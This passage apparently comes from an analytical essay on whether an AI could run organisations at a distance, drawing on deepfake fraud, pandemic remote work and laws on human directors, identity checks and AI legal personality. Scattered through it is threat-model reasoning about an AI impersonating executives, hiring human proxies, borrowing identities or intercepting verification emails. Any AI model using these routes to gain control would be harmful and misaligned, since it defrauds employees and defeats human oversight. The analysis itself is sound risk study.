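An impersonator doesn't have to spend time building a following. In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses as an executive, a colleague or a supplier and gets an employee to send money. Americans reported losing $3.05 billion this way in 2025, up from about $2.8 billion the year before, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026). Criminals posing as government officials took another $797.9 million, according to the FBI. The bureau also counted AI-related fraud for the first time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts those losses at nearly $893 million, from 22,364 complaints.

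An employee who pays a false invoice because the finance director seems to have emailed asking for it is obeying a command. The director's physical presence is irrelevant, since the employee would have paid just as readily if the email had been real. Losses from this kind of fraud are therefore good evidence that people obey the authority of a position. We can't use them to work out how often the fraud succeeds, because most people who ignore a suspicious email never report it.

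In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first, but a video call with people who appeared to be the CFO and several colleagues reassured him. According to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), everyone else on the call was a *deepfake*, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. He made 15 transfers worth a total of HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

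Police said at the time that the false colleagues on the call had mostly given orders and hardly interacted with him, much like Milgram's recorded experimenter. The colleagues may have mattered as much as the boss, because they made it look as though everyone else accepted the instruction. An AI can simulate a whole group of people who agree with it, which used to require several accomplices.

### The policeman on the telephone

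A series of hoax calls shows that an impostor can get people to do much worse things than hand over money. For about ten years up to 2004, a man telephoned restaurants and shops in some 30 American states, said he was a police officer and accused an employee of theft. In around 70 known cases, managers detained the employee and carried out humiliating searches on the caller's instructions. At a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004, an assistant manager held an 18-year-old worker in an office for about three hours. The assistant manager called in her fiancé to keep watch, and he sexually assaulted the worker while the caller gave him orders.

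The assault stopped after a maintenance man, whom the caller also tried to direct, refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, who had been asleep, not on the other line as the caller had said. A jury later acquitted the man prosecutors accused of making the calls.

Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so we can't use the 70 cases to judge whether people obey a false policeman more often than they obeyed Milgram's experimenter by telephone. The cases are evidence, though, that a voice alone can get people to do harmful things. The caller began with a request that sounded almost normal, to hold a suspected thief until officers arrived, and went further a step at a time. He also relied on the real power of American police officers to arrest people who obstruct them.

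### Employees whom nobody had met

American officials say thousands of North Koreans work remotely for foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay to their government. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping some of them get jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million. Some of these workers kept their jobs for months or years, so their colleagues evidently accepted people they knew only through a screen.

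But the workers needed Chapman. Investigators found more than 90 laptops in her home, which employers had supplied to staff who they thought lived in the United States. In November 2025 three other Americans pleaded guilty to lending workers their identities and looking after their computers. Prosecutors said two of them had also taken drug tests in the workers' place. The workers were mostly in North Korea, China or Russia, where American police couldn't reach them, so the helpers went to prison. An AI in the same position would be just as hard to arrest, but it would also depend on human helpers whom police could easily arrest.

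Some employers found out quickly. KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other firms' staff to recognise fraud, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews. It cut off his access soon after his laptop arrived, when its security software detected someone loading malware. Checks have since become stricter, and some companies now insist on meeting new remote staff in person.

An AI could do much of the programming that these workers did, and might hire helpers as they did. That would give it wages and access to a company's systems, but no authority over anyone. The North Koreans took orders from their managers like other junior staff, and a manager who became suspicious could dismiss them without knowing who they were.

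### How long borrowed authority lasts

One phone call to the real boss can expose an impostor. The Arup employee checked with head office, and the company was investigating within about a week of the first message. Banks can sometimes reverse the damage too. According to Security Point Break, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to take in the cases it handled in 2025.

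Suppose each false order has a 5% chance of making somebody check. The chance that nobody has checked after 15 orders, the number of transfers at Arup, is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. After 100 orders, it is below 1%. A more skilful impostor who cut the risk to 1% per order would get through 100 orders 37% of the time. An AI could therefore probably keep up a deception longer than a human criminal, but someone running a large company gives thousands of orders a year.

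Most frauds also stay within the victim's ordinary work. A finance employee sends money every day, and the 15 Arup transfers were unusual mainly in their size. Arup told Dezeen that the fraud had not affected its business operations or compromised its internal systems. If the false finance chief had ordered the Hong Kong office to stop work on all its buildings, dozens of engineers would have called London to question the order.

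The fraud at Arup worked partly because the transaction was supposed to be confidential. But an order that needs many people to act together has to be public, like a coup plotter's broadcast, so the real office-holder will hear it too. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The imitation was poor, and the government had warned people to expect one. Zelensky almost immediately released a video denying it, and no unit is known to have surrendered because of it. A perfect imitation might have caused more confusion, but he could still have denied it.

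A false order can do lasting damage even if people believe it only briefly. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century later, says that when the First Emperor of China died on a journey in 210 BC, his chancellor and a senior eunuch hid the death and forged a letter ordering the emperor's eldest son, Fusu, to kill himself. The general Meng Tian, who commanded a large army alongside Fusu, urged him to ask for confirmation first, but Fusu obeyed immediately, and the plotters put a younger brother on the throne. Some modern historians doubt the story because another early text says the emperor had chosen the younger son himself.

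If Sima Qian is right, the forgers succeeded because they were already at court. They had the emperor's seal, and any messenger Fusu sent to check would have had to get past them. An AI that sent orders from outside an organisation would have no such protection. An AI assistant that handled all of a chief executive's messages would be much better placed, because it could answer the emails employees sent to check whether an order was real. To get a reliable answer, employees would have to ask the chief executive face to face.

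## What did the pandemic show about running organisations at a distance?

In the spring of 2020, governments told people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19, and hardly any office workers could speak to their chief executive face to face. Organisations that had always met in person had a few weeks, sometimes a few days, to move their work online. This unintentionally tested the second premise, that orders, contracts and payments can all travel through digital channels. The pandemic is in some ways a better test than the history of famous rulers who governed by letter, because it involved thousands of ordinary organisations at once, and researchers could compare the same people in the same jobs before and after the move.

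### From the boardroom to the meat plant

Company boards had the least trouble. Most company law already let directors meet by telephone, and Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, had allowed shareholder meetings entirely online since 2000.

Parliaments had to improvise ways to meet and vote remotely. Brazil's Senate held a remote vote on 20 March 2020. Six days later, members of the European Parliament received ballot papers by email, printed and signed them, and emailed back a picture. The British House of Commons let up to 120 members at a time join its debates by video, and in May its members voted online. Laws passed this way had the same force as any others because officials accepted the rules that allowed remote voting. But the Commons had met in person to pass those rules, and it went back to voting in person in June.

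In May 2020 the United States Supreme Court heard arguments by telephone for the first time, and a judge in Singapore sentenced a man to death in a hearing on Zoom. The judge was elsewhere, but prison officers were with the prisoner. Jury trials were harder to move online. England and Wales stopped new jury trials in March 2020 and restarted them two months later in a few court buildings. The backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, grew from about 40,000 cases to about 60,000 by mid-2021. A jury in Austin, Texas, tried a speeding case by video in August 2020, but few courts did this for serious crimes.

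Most money was already digital, but about a quarter of the 159 million relief payments that the American government had made by early June 2020 went out by post, as paper cheques or prepaid cards. Many governments passed emergency rules that let notaries and witnesses work by video.

Most physical work stayed on site. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely at home. They used surveys that describe what each occupation involves. As the Economics Observatory explains, they ruled out any occupation that requires operating vehicles or equipment, or that mainly involves walking or running. The jobs that could be done at home paid 46% of all wages, so on average they paid about 45% more than the rest. They included most management jobs but hardly any in construction or food preparation, so most managers could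 give orders from home while most of the people carrying out physical work had to be on site. The share of jobs that could be done at home was lower in poorer countries.

Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports that just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic, and that Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound on the share of US jobs that can be done from home. In an article for the economists' network CEPR, Dingel and Neiman also warned that these jobs may depend on others that can't be done from home.

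The meat company Tyson soon ran into this problem. In April 2020 it suspended work at its pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, because so many workers had caught the virus or were staying away. At the worst point that spring, American plants were slaughtering roughly 40% fewer cattle and pigs than a year earlier. On 28 April President Trump signed an order intended to keep meat plants open, but it couldn't cure sick workers. As at United Furniture, an announcement was enough to close the Waterloo plant, but running it required workers to come in. The plant reopened in May, after Tyson had tested its workers and put barriers between them.

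Britain's statistics office counted 10.6 million key workers, a third of everyone in work, in fields such as health care, food and transport. Some of them could work from home, but most kept travelling to work, which allowed other people to stay at home.

### What distance cost

The effects of lockdown are hard to separate from those of remote work, because people who had just started working at home were often also looking after children or worrying about their parents. To separate them, Yang, Holtz and colleagues, in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, used Microsoft employees who had worked from home before the pandemic. Any change in those employees' habits after March 2020 presumably came from the pandemic itself, so the researchers subtracted it from the change among employees who had just left the office to estimate the effect of remote work alone.

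*When everyone works remotely, communication and collaboration suffer, study finds* (2021) describes a study of the emails, messages, calls and meetings of about 61,000 American Microsoft employees. The records didn't include what anyone said. Because 18% of Microsoft's staff had already worked remotely before the pandemic, the study could separate the effects of remote work from those of the pandemic. Company-wide remote work cut the share of collaboration time that people spent with colleagues in other groups by about a quarter. People formed more connections within their own groups, but they were slower to add new collaborators and to drop old ones. They also used more email and messages. Many people felt they were always in meetings, but the study attributes this to the pandemic, since remote work by itself reduced the hours people spent in meetings and calls by about 5%.

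Microsoft's revenue grew by 18% in the year to June 2021, so its more closed networks did no obvious harm to the business in the short run. They could still matter to anyone running a company remotely, because managers often hear about trouble through a friend in another department. If those contacts shrink, managers have to rely more on what their own subordinates tell them, as the East India Company's directors did for two centuries. But Microsoft's network data end in June 2020, only about three months after the offices closed, as Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* notes, so they may partly reflect people still getting used to the change.

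*Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) also had a measure of output. It studied 10,384 people at HCL Technologies, an Indian IT company, from April 2019 to August 2020. The company sets goals for each level from the chief executive down, and supervisors turn them into monthly targets for individuals. Software on employees' computers recorded when they were actively working. The table below gives the simple averages before and after the move to working from home. Its last three rows cover a smaller group of employees.

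| Average per employee | In the office | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of active work per day | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Output, as a percentage of target | 100.8 | 100.3 |
| Hours per week free of meetings, calls and email, in blocks of two hours or more | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Online calls per week | 0.4 | 21.5 |
| One-to-one meetings with the manager per week | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Employees kept meeting their targets but took longer to do so. After allowing for trends and for differences between people and teams, Gibbs and colleagues estimate that working from home added 1.6 to 2.1 hours to the day and cut output per hour by between 8% and 19%. At the upper estimate, an employee who had stuck to a 40-hour week would have finished only about 90 of every 100 tasks. Productivity fell more for people with children at home, but it also fell a good deal for those without. The fall began as soon as people went home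 and didn't vary with infections, which suggests that the pandemic wasn't the main cause.

From HCL's point of view, the chain of command kept working. The targets stayed the same, and employees worked unpaid hours to meet them. The company's revenue and workforce both grew by more than 5% in 2020. Employees bore most of the burden, and might not have done so for long if they had thought the arrangement was permanent or their employer was about to disappear.

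Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, ran their experiment before the pandemic, so the pandemic could not affect the results. From January 2017 they hired 235 people in Chennai, India, for eight weeks of data entry and randomly assigned them to work in an office or at home. Both groups had the same laptops, tasks, pay and managers. The people at home typed about 18% fewer correct entries per minute. Two thirds of the gap existed on the first day, and the rest arose because people in the office learned faster. On difficult tasks the gap was about 30% by the same measure.

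Data entry needs no teamwork, so a lack of collaboration can't explain why the people working at home were slower. They were also well supervised, since their laptops photographed them every 15 minutes and they came in every Monday to hand over their work. Most of the difference in speed probably came from noise, interruptions and the lack of a working routine, which even a better manager could not fix remotely.

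This experiment's early rounds also provide accidental evidence about orders. Of the first 50 people who preferred to work at home but were randomly assigned to the office, 40 quit as soon as they heard. The researchers then screened applicants more carefully and offered a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a week's earnings, to anyone who completed the first week. After that, people who didn't get their preferred location were no more likely to leave than people who did. In Simon's terms, a week's pay brought working at the office within the zone of acceptance of people who were at least open to it.

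### Ideas and questions

Video seems to be worse for some kinds of conversation than others. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav put 602 people in random pairs and asked them to think of creative uses for a product, either in the same room or by video. The pairs on video came up with fewer ideas but were better at choosing their best one, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*. They also spent more time looking at each other and less looking round the room, and people who looked round the room had more ideas. Nature Asia reports a second experiment with 1,490 people at five sites of a telecommunications company in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. The pairs on video again produced fewer ideas and were no worse at picking the best one. They trusted each other about as much as the pairs who met in person.

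This is a fairly mild handicap for someone who wants to command. A manager who already knows what the staff should do needs to choose and explain, and both seem to work well enough by video. The handicap would matter more to an organisation that depends on people inventing things together.

Distance does more harm to the teaching of new people. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied 1,055 software engineers at a large online retailer. Colleagues had to review and comment on an engineer's code before it went live. While the offices were open, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Most of this advantage disappeared when everyone began working from home. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that losing proximity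 cut feedback by 18.3%, with the largest losses for young and recently hired engineers. Being ten minutes' walk apart reduced feedback as much as being several hundred miles apart. Even one distant colleague reduced the feedback between teammates who still sat side by side, probably because the whole team then held its daily meeting by video.

When the company later asked staff to come in three days a week, teams based in one place became 1.4 percentage points less likely than scattered teams to introduce serious bugs. Such bugs affected about 3.5% of all programs. But senior engineers wrote less of their own code when they sat near people who wanted help.

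An AI could write as many comments as a junior engineer could read, and it would have no code of its own to neglect. But about half of the lost feedback would have come after the first round of comments, often in reply to the junior engineer's questions. People asked fewer questions when they no longer sat near their colleagues. More comments from an AI would not solve this unless people felt freer to ask a machine a stupid question. They might, since people in the experiments with AI supervisors worried less about being judged by an algorithm than by a person.

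### Six years at home

Most of these studies cover a few months. The best long record comes from Tempo, a Turkish company that answers calls for banks, phone companies and others. In March 2020 it sent its 3,500 call-centre agents home within two weeks, supplying laptops and internet support, and decided to stay fully remote after the lockdowns ended. *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) follows agents who served one of Tempo's clients from January 2019 to January 2023. A central system sent each call to the next free agent, and all the agents earned the national minimum wage before and after the switch to remote work.

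Agents who stayed throughout had handled 9.9 calls an hour in the office. Working from home after the lockdowns, they handled about one more, a gain of 10.5%, mainly because each call took less time. Aksoy and colleagues think calls got shorter mainly because homes were quieter than the office. Customers' ratings stayed level or improved. Because agents no longer had to live near an office, Tempo could hire more graduates without raising pay, and the share of women among its agents rose from half to about three quarters.

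Call-centre work suits this arrangement unusually well, because software divides it into short tasks and measures each one. But the data entry in Chennai was just as easy to divide and measure, and workers there did worse at home. Noisy, crowded homes may explain part of the difference. The Turkish agents had also learned their job in an office first, while many of the Chennai workers had never worked in one.

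Tempo's records provide a test of that explanation. Some people started in the office just before the lockdown, while others with similar backgrounds started just after it and trained entirely online. The remote starters were faster at first, but the office starters overtook them after about six months, and fewer of them quit. Interviews with staff suggested that early contact had helped people make friends and cope with difficulties. However, Tempo had also given the remote starters less classroom-style training and put them on the phones sooner, so the lack of face-to-face contact may not fully explain the difference. The company now brings new remote staff into an office at least one day a month.

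We can learn little about an absent commander from studies of hybrid work, where people divide the week between home and office, because hybrid employees still meet their managers. More than half of Fortune 100 companies required full-time office attendance by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Nicholas Bloom, one of the researchers on the Tempo study, told the magazine that such rules have more to do with planned layoffs or the chief executive's taste than with productivity. He favours two days in the office and three at home. If he is right about the rules, the return to the office is weak evidence that remote management had failed.

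The return to the office also tested how far employees will follow an order from a distance. The online retailer in the study of engineers first encouraged its staff to come in two days a week, and its door records show that they came in an average of 0.6 days. When it called for three days, they came in 1.9. These employees had done what their managers asked over a screen for two years, but they were slow to comply when asked to leave home. Scientific American reported that Goldman Sachs had demanded a full return, but only about half its staff had complied by February 2022.

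### What stayed the same

The pandemic changed the communication channel and left nearly everything else the same, so it can show little beyond the effect of that change. It is good evidence on the second premise but very poor evidence on the third, about obedience to an AI, and the fourth, about what else a sender needs.

When work went remote in 2020, employees took orders from the same people as before. An HCL engineer in April had the same supervisor as in February, and knew that this supervisor could affect promotion and pay. Some companies have since tried AI agents as managers, but in 2020 the managers were human and their staff had mostly met them, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a new kind of boss.

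Much of the trust and skill had also been built earlier, in the office. At the online retailer, engineers who had spent more time on teams that sat together kept writing better code after the offices closed. An organisation can rely on such trust and skill for years before it notices that newcomers aren't adding to them. The same company began hiring older engineers when its offices closed and went back to younger ones when the offices reopened, which suggests that it was looking for people who already had skills it could no longer easily teach.

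People working at home relied on others to keep the power on, stock the shops and deliver their laptops. The supervisors in power stations and warehouses stayed on site with their crews. A company could therefore move its entire staff online without testing whether a country's physical work could be directed remotely.

Finally, states went on enforcing rules, and in some ways enforced more of them. On the evening of 23 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told people on television that they must stay at home. Within about a week, road traffic had fallen to less than half its normal level. The regulations that made the instruction enforceable in England came into force only on 26 March, so people who stayed in on the first two days were following a broadcast that did not yet have the force of law. This is an impressive case of power through words, but Johnson was the head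 of the government, many people were already frightened of the virus, and the order was again mostly about what not to do. Over the following two years the police in England and Wales issued more than 100,000 fines for breaking the rules.

During the pandemic, the state suspended one use of force. From November 2020 until the end of May 2021, bailiffs in England could not carry out most evictions, although courts could still hear landlords' claims. Most tenants kept paying rent without an immediate threat of force, as Macaulay's businessmen would have predicted. The share of private renters in arrears rose from roughly 3% before the pandemic to roughly 9% at the end of 2020, but many of those in arrears had lost income and couldn't pay. This suggests that fear of the bailiff was not the only reason people paid, but tenants knew that the ban was temporary and that they would still owe any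 unpaid rent when evictions resumed. No country abolished bailiffs for good in 2020, which would have been a much better test.

### Companies with no office to go back to

A company founded and staffed online can show whether an organisation can run at a distance without relationships first formed in an office. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, grew out of a free program that Dmytro Zaporozhets, a programmer in Ukraine, began in 2011. Sid Sijbrandij, a Dutch entrepreneur, hired him after he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to work on it full-time. When GitLab sold shares to the public in October 2021, it had about 1,350 staff in more than 65 countries and no offices, and investors valued it at about $11 billion. Its managers had for years hired, directed and dismissed people online, many of whom had never worked beside a colleague.

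Wider evidence on such companies is mixed. UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, reports research in which young companies that worked remotely increased their employee growth by about 7% after Covid struck, while bigger companies saw no comparable rise. Fully remote start-ups could hire from anywhere and paid salaries 2% to 5% lower. But *Startups With Onsite Employees Grow 3 1/2 Times Faster* (Blank, 2023) reports that revenue at very young companies with staff in an office grew three and a half times as fast as at solely remote ones. The two findings don't directly conflict, because one is about headcount and the other about revenue. Blank's comparison may also partly reflect the kinds of founders and businesses that choose an office. The research that UNC Kenan-Flagler reports measured productivity by programmers' activity on the coding site GitHub. Even one of its co-authors concludes,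 in *Remote Work's Impact on Productivity*, that remote work is neither uniformly good nor bad for a company.

GitLab's example matters for an AI because it shows that daily management doesn't require a manager's body, even when an employee is new. A new employee can accept a boss they know only through video calls and documents. Yet the companies most committed to remote work still pay for people to meet. GitLab has flown its staff to company gatherings, and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, used to bring all its staff together for a week each year. They may do this partly because it is fun, but that is probably not the only reason, since the gatherings are expensive and these companies save money by having no offices.

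The other gaps remain. GitLab's software runs in data centres that technicians maintain in person, and its customers' own employees do whatever physical work the software supports. Its contracts are enforceable because courts recognise the company and can find its assets. Sijbrandij was a human being with a name and a history. GitLab's founders spent part of early 2015 in California with Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and trains their founders, so some of the company's first backers had met him in person before anyone bought its shares online.

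## Which acts does the law reserve for a person, or for a person who is present?

GitLab has no offices, but it is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a human being. The directors don't have to be in Delaware or in the same room as each other, so a law can require a human without requiring that person to be in a particular place.

A *presence requirement* is a legal rule that an act counts only if a person is physically there, as witnesses must be for an English will. Other rules reserve a role for a *natural person*, a human being rather than a company or other legal person. A director, for example, may have to be a natural person but can do the whole job by phone. Identity rules require proof of who is behind an act, as when a bank asks for a passport before opening an account.

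Lawmakers require people to be present mostly to prevent fraud and *duress*, which is pressure that leaves someone no real choice. They reserve roles for humans so that there is somebody to fine, ban or imprison, and they demand proof of identity so that the authorities can find that person.

English law doesn't require company directors to live in the country, so the humans on another planet in Karnofsky's comparison could serve on the board of an English company if they had passports. An AI couldn't, even if it ran on a server in Leeds, so its lack of a body isn't what keeps it off the board.

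### Witnesses and notaries

An American notary checks who is signing a document and whether they are signing willingly. Some states began to accept electronic signatures and seals in the 2000s, but many still required the signer to appear in person before the notary, according to *Remote Electronic Notarization* by the National Association of Secretaries of State. In 2011, Virginia became the first state to let signers appear by video, and Montana followed in 2015.

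Fewer than half the states had laws allowing remote online notarization when the pandemic began. Governors then issued emergency orders, and legislatures made many of the changes permanent. In *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?*, Motto (2026), writing for a company that sells the service, counts 49 states and the District of Columbia. California, the exception, has passed a law, but NotaryLive reports that it won't take full effect until the state finishes a technology project due by January 2030.

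In a typical video notarisation, the signer shows an identity document to the camera, software checks it, and the notary watches the person sign and keeps a recording. State lawmakers evidently decided that physical presence served mainly to check identity and willingness, and that video could do this well enough. Similarly, the Delaware Code lets shareholders who join a meeting remotely "be deemed present in person" if the company takes reasonable steps to verify who they are.

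In England, the Wills Act 1837 requires the person making a will to sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses. In September 2020 the government let the witnesses watch by video and, according to The Gazette, backdated the change to 31 January 2020. The person making the will signed on camera and then sent the paper to the witnesses, who signed it on another call. Video witnessing has not been legal since 1 February 2024, according to Abbott's *Is witnessing wills via video legal in England and Wales?*. Wills made by video while it was legal remain valid, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2024).

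Legal Futures' *Government brings video-witnessing of wills to an end* quotes the minister, Lord Bellamy, who was cautious because people might not follow the formalities properly or somebody might unduly influence the person making the will. Which?'s *Witnessing of wills by video comes to an end* reports that only half of the solicitors who answered a Law Society survey supported video witnessing.

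Wills are probably a harder case than most notarised documents. Someone who discovers a forged sale of their house can testify in court, but the person who made a will is dead by the time the family argues about it. If the will was witnessed by video, a son standing out of the camera's view could have told his mother what to sign. For now, witnesses still have to be there in person. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, published a final report on wills in 2025, and Withers' *Modernising Wills* (2025) calls the report's recommendations the biggest overhaul in 200 years.

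English deeds, which people use for most transfers of land, need a witness who is physically present when an individual signs. A company needs no witness if two of its directors sign.

Governments relaxed presence requirements within weeks in 2020, when the pandemic gave them a strong enough reason. But a human still had to sign, either in person or by video. An AI could try to impersonate the signer on video, as criminals impersonated Arup's finance chief, but the notary would have a recording of the fraud.

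### Human directors

Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. According to the Act's official notes, the other directors can be companies. Before this rule, a private company could have another company as its only director, so a creditor trying to find out who was in charge might find only a chain of companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with narrow exceptions, but the law firm Burness Paull says the ban has not taken effect.

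Delaware is stricter about corporations, because section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires each director to be a natural person. Section 141(a) lets others manage a corporation under the board's direction, so the directors don't have to make every decision themselves. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Delaware act of April 2026 also bars AI agents from holding a licence as a nurse or physician.

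A company's human director may have little part in running it. In the late 1990s a review for the British government estimated that residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 inhabitants, held some 15,000 company directorships. Islanders lent their names for a fee and signed what clients sent them. An English court disqualified one of them, who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. An AI that needed a human director could presumably find someone just as willing to sign without asking questions.

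Directors have a duty under English law to exercise independent judgement, so one who did whatever an AI told him would probably be breaking it. The law can also treat someone who habitually instructs the directors as a *shadow director*, who owes duties to the company too. But a shadow director has to be a person. If the instructions come from software, a court may be able to punish only the human director, unless the software was acting for somebody else.

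### Proof of identity

Until recently, Britain's company register, Companies House, hardly checked directors' identities. In 2013 a businessman called Kevin Brewer registered a company and listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director without his knowledge. Brewer said he did it to expose the weakness. He later did the same with other politicians, and in 2018 he became the first person in Britain convicted of this kind of false filing.

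Identity checks for company directors became compulsory on 18 November 2025 (Companies House, 2025). New directors must pass one before they can form a company or join an existing board, and existing directors had a 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters' *Compulsory identity verification rollout to begin on 18 November 2025*. Think Digital Partners (2025) reported an official estimate that 6 to 7 million people would need to verify themselves, but only about 200,000 had done so by that August. Checks on companies that serve as directors come later. People can verify themselves through a government website or an authorised firm, so most need not visit an office.

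Banks have checked their customers for much longer, mainly to prevent money laundering. Before a British bank opens an account for a company, it has to establish who ultimately owns or controls the company and identify whoever claims to act for it. Here too, people can usually prove their identity through a phone app that compares their passport with a live picture of their face.

An AI can't pass these checks honestly, because it has no identity for them to confirm. It could use somebody else's, as the North Korean remote workers did.

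TradeBytes (2026) reported a company's claim that its AI agent, Manfred, had an American bank account and was the first to have "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation. Software may well have filled in the forms, but Manfred presumably had a human sponsor, because an American company normally needs a tax number to open an account, and the application for that number has to name a human who controls the company. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said an AI agent probably couldn't start a limited liability company because of the "human touches" in the process.

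### Software as a legal person

Identity checks would be less of an obstacle if the AI had *legal personality*, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Companies have it, which is why United Furniture could own trucks. AI systems don't, so an AI can't currently own a building or make a contract in its own name.

Software can make contracts for someone else. In a 1971 case, an English court had to decide what terms a driver had accepted when an automatic machine gave him a car park ticket. The judges readily found a contract between the driver and the car park's owner, although no human had spoken to the driver. An AI agent that orders paper for an office does much the same as the ticket machine, but with far more discretion. The order binds whoever put the agent to work, though courts may still have to decide what happens when it buys something its user never wanted.

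Several American states have passed laws to keep AI from being a legal person. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person", as FastDemocracy records. The sponsors acted partly because some companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). A company in Tennessee could presumably still give a robot that title, but the robot would be the company's property.

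Other states are considering similar bills. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar Ohioans from marrying an AI. Its sponsor wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it (Evans, 2025, *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*). Trau reported in November that the state would probably pass no AI rules before its December deadline (2026, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*). In Kentucky, a representative announced a bill in September to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

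The laws that deny AI systems legal personality change very little for now, because AI systems had none to lose. They also don't stop an AI from running a company that is already a legal person. The Regulatory Review calls these laws premature. Its claim that they close the question permanently seems too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute.

### A company with no members

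Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might already let software do this with no human behind it. His idea uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. An LLC can write most of its own rules in an operating agreement. The plan works like this:

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human writes an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides, and must continue even if it has no members.
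3. The human transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The human resigns as a member.

The company still exists as a legal person, so it can own property and make contracts. Only the program decides what the company does, so it can use the company's legal powers without being a legal person itself.

The plan's weak point is the human's resignation. Under the model law that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves if it has no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule. He suggested that if a court disagreed, a human could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both.

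Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would be unlikely to accept the result. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thought such companies were possible and would be dangerous, especially in the hands of criminals, because they would have no human to punish. He also doubted that states would prevent them, since states compete for the fees companies pay. Scherer's prediction about the courts seems plausible, because judges tend to resist a reading that would leave nobody responsible. But LoPucki's worry doesn't depend on Bayern's loophole, because a state could openly invite AI-run companies.

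### Delaware's draft

Delaware is now considering something close to that. A June 2026 draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. Companies would test AICs under state supervision in a 30-month programme. Fees and taxes from companies already bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a huge benefit to that revenue.

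The draft would block both of Bayern's routes. An AIC must have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware business. It dissolves if it has no member, and one AIC can't be the member of another. The member can retrain the AI or dissolve the company at any time. The applicant must also swear that it is technically able to shut the agent down.

The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could sign contracts and file lawsuits. But the draft lets only the member, who owns the company, start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. If a customer didn't pay, an AI manager would have to ask the owner to go to court.

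The draft bill would let software run a company, but it also contains a new requirement for human presence. Each AIC needs a registered agent to accept legal papers, and the agent must have an office in Delaware with a human manager who is generally there during business hours. The agent can't operate solely by remote communication, so someone can deliver a lawsuit in person.

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, who heads the AI company Norm Ai, defended the plan in Fortune in July 2026, as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports. They argued that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". This is true of the company, but the bill also protects its owner. If the AIC has enough capital, the owner generally isn't liable for what it does, unless the owner used it for fraud or let it act outside its stated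 purpose. A victim whose losses exceed that capital might recover only part of them. The required minimum is therefore very important, and the draft lets the secretary of state set it.

The plan has met some opposition. James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) that legislators had not yet introduced the bill as of 19 November.

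### Rights to trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, go further than Delaware and argue that some AI systems should have their own rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm. Their main argument is that these rights would make humans safer, and it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

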